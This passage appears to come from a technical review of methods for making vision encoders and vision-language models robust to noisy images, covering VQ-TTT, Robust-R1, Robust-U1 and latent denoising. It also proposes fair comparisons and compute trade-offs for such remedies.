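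NAFNet's poor result is consistent with the good result for the denoiser of Lu and colleagues. Lu and colleagues trained their denoiser on exactly the noise used in the test, and trained their encoder on the denoiser's output. NAFNet was trained on camera noise but tested on artificial Gaussian noise, and a denoiser can fit one type of noise just as a classifier can. The models that received NAFNet's output also had not been trained on it.

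### Adjusting the image during the test

Xing and colleagues propose a remedy of their own, called VQ-TTT, which sharpens or blurs each image to suit the model. If *v* is the image and *v* ∗ *K*<sub>*s*</sub> a version blurred by a bell curve with a width of *s* pixels, the model receives

$$v'=(1+b)\,v-b\,(v*K_s).$$

A positive *b* sharpens the image and a negative one blurs it. VQ-TTT adjusts *b* and *s* during the test, along with about 100,000 added parameters in the first two layers of the vision encoder. It chooses values that minimise the entropy of the answer probabilities, which makes the model more confident in its answer.

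Blurring could be useful in strong noise because it averages neighbouring pixels. For independent noise, a blur with a width of *s* pixels leaves a share of the noise power of about

$$\frac{1}{4\pi s^2},$$

which is 2 percent at a width of 2 pixels, a reduction of 17 dB. It also removes fine detail. Maximising confidence is a risky way to choose the amount of blur, though, because a model can be very confident while its answers are no better than chance, as in Fauzan and Surya's fog test.

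The reported results do not test VQ-TTT on noise. For both LLaVA models, the starting scores equal the clean-image scores on four of the five question sets, so the gains of 0.1 to 2.7 points on those sets appear to be on clean images. Both models got worse on MME's cognition tasks. Testing VQ-TTT against a fixed blur on noisy images would show whether the adjustment adds anything.

### Training vision-language models on degraded images

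Newer methods train the VLM itself to handle degraded images. *Robust-R1* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to name the type and strength of the degradation, describe its effects, work out what the clean image would show and then answer. It applied random combinations of 16 degradations, one of which is noise, to images from 10,000 training questions. GPT-4o wrote the example reasoning with the correct answers in its prompt.

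A quarter of the data taught the model this format. The rest served for reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several responses and training favours those with higher rewards. The published reward has one part for identifying the degradation and one for the length of the reasoning, but none for a correct answer. For predicted types τ<sub>*i*</sub> with strengths *s*<sub>*i*</sub> and true ones marked with a star, the first part is

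$$r=\sum_{i,j}\Big(\mathbf{1}[\tau_i=\tau_j^*]\,(1-|s_i-s_j^*|)-\mathbf{1}[\tau_i\ne\tau_j^*]\Big).$$

As written, this formula discourages complete answers. If an image has three degradations and the model identifies all three perfectly, the matching pairs add 3 points but the six other pairs subtract 6, for a total of −3. The code may calculate the reward differently, so anyone repeating the work should check it.

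Tang and colleagues report that their model outperformed the general and robust models they compared it with on R-Bench. This R-Bench tests models on images with realistic degradations and is unrelated to the question set about relations that has the same name. They also report that their model lost less accuracy than the others on three general question sets. Training on GPT-4o's reasoning could improve a model even without degraded images, so a fair control would be a model trained on the same questions and reasoning format with clean images.

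The method is also limited in extreme noise because the vision encoder and the connector stay frozen, so the language model can only learn to use their output better. Lu's results for the released DINOv2 suggest that a frozen encoder can lose much of the information still present in an image at a sigma of 255.

*Robust-U1* (2026) combines training with restoration. The model first recovers a clearer version of the image, then answers from the damaged and recovered images together. Keeping the damaged image is sensible because the model can use it to check details that the restoration may have changed. However, producing a second image takes time, and the model has more input to process.

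Another approach restores a model's internal representation of the image instead of its pixels. *Beyond Feature Fidelity* (2026) describes latent denoising as training a model to recover the features that a teacher model computes from clean input. It notes that these methods are mostly judged by how close the recovered features are to the clean ones. This measure alone can mislead, as it did for the fine-tuned CLIP encoder whose embeddings hardly changed under compression but no longer distinguished between categories. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) also includes a more direct test, which applies ImageNet-C-style distortions to a range of question sets.

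### Four comparisons for any remedy

The methods being compared should have equal training budgets, including the denoiser, any teacher that the developer later discards and any runs used to choose settings. The frozen-teacher version on ImageNet should be compared with an encoder trained on noisy images for at least 170 epochs. Results at several training lengths are better, because they show whether the remedy raises the final accuracy or only reaches the same accuracy sooner.

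Clean accuracy matters according to how many clean images the user has. Let *A* be the accuracy of the ordinary model and *B* that of the remedy. The remedy gives more correct answers overall if the share of noisy images is above

$$q=\frac{A_{\text{clean}}-B_{\text{clean}}}{(A_{\text{clean}}-B_{\text{clean}})+(B_{\text{noisy}}-A_{\text{noisy}})}.$$

For the released DINOv2 and the frozen-teacher encoder, *q* is 41 percent at a sigma of 255 and 84 percent at a sigma of 100. This assumes the user can switch between a clean-image probe and a noisy-image probe for the released version. A user who can recognise noisy images reliably enough to switch probes could also keep both encoders and send each image to the better one.

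Testing on unfamiliar noise is as important for a denoiser as for a model trained on noise, and cloud-like noise is a good choice for both. Lu and colleagues could start by testing each of their Gaussian, shot and speckle encoders on the other two types of noise, which would require no new pretraining.

If two remedies are similarly accurate, the one that needs less compute is better. Training happens once, but a denoiser has to run on every image. Lu and colleagues' longer training runs took about 65 hours on four GPUs, or 260 GPU-hours. A denoiser that needed 10 milliseconds of GPU time per image would use that much after about 94 million images. For a smaller collection, putting a denoiser in front of an existing encoder would take less compute than training, if the encoder works well on denoised images. A fixed blur needs almost no compute, so any remedy that needs more should also be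 more accurate than the blur.
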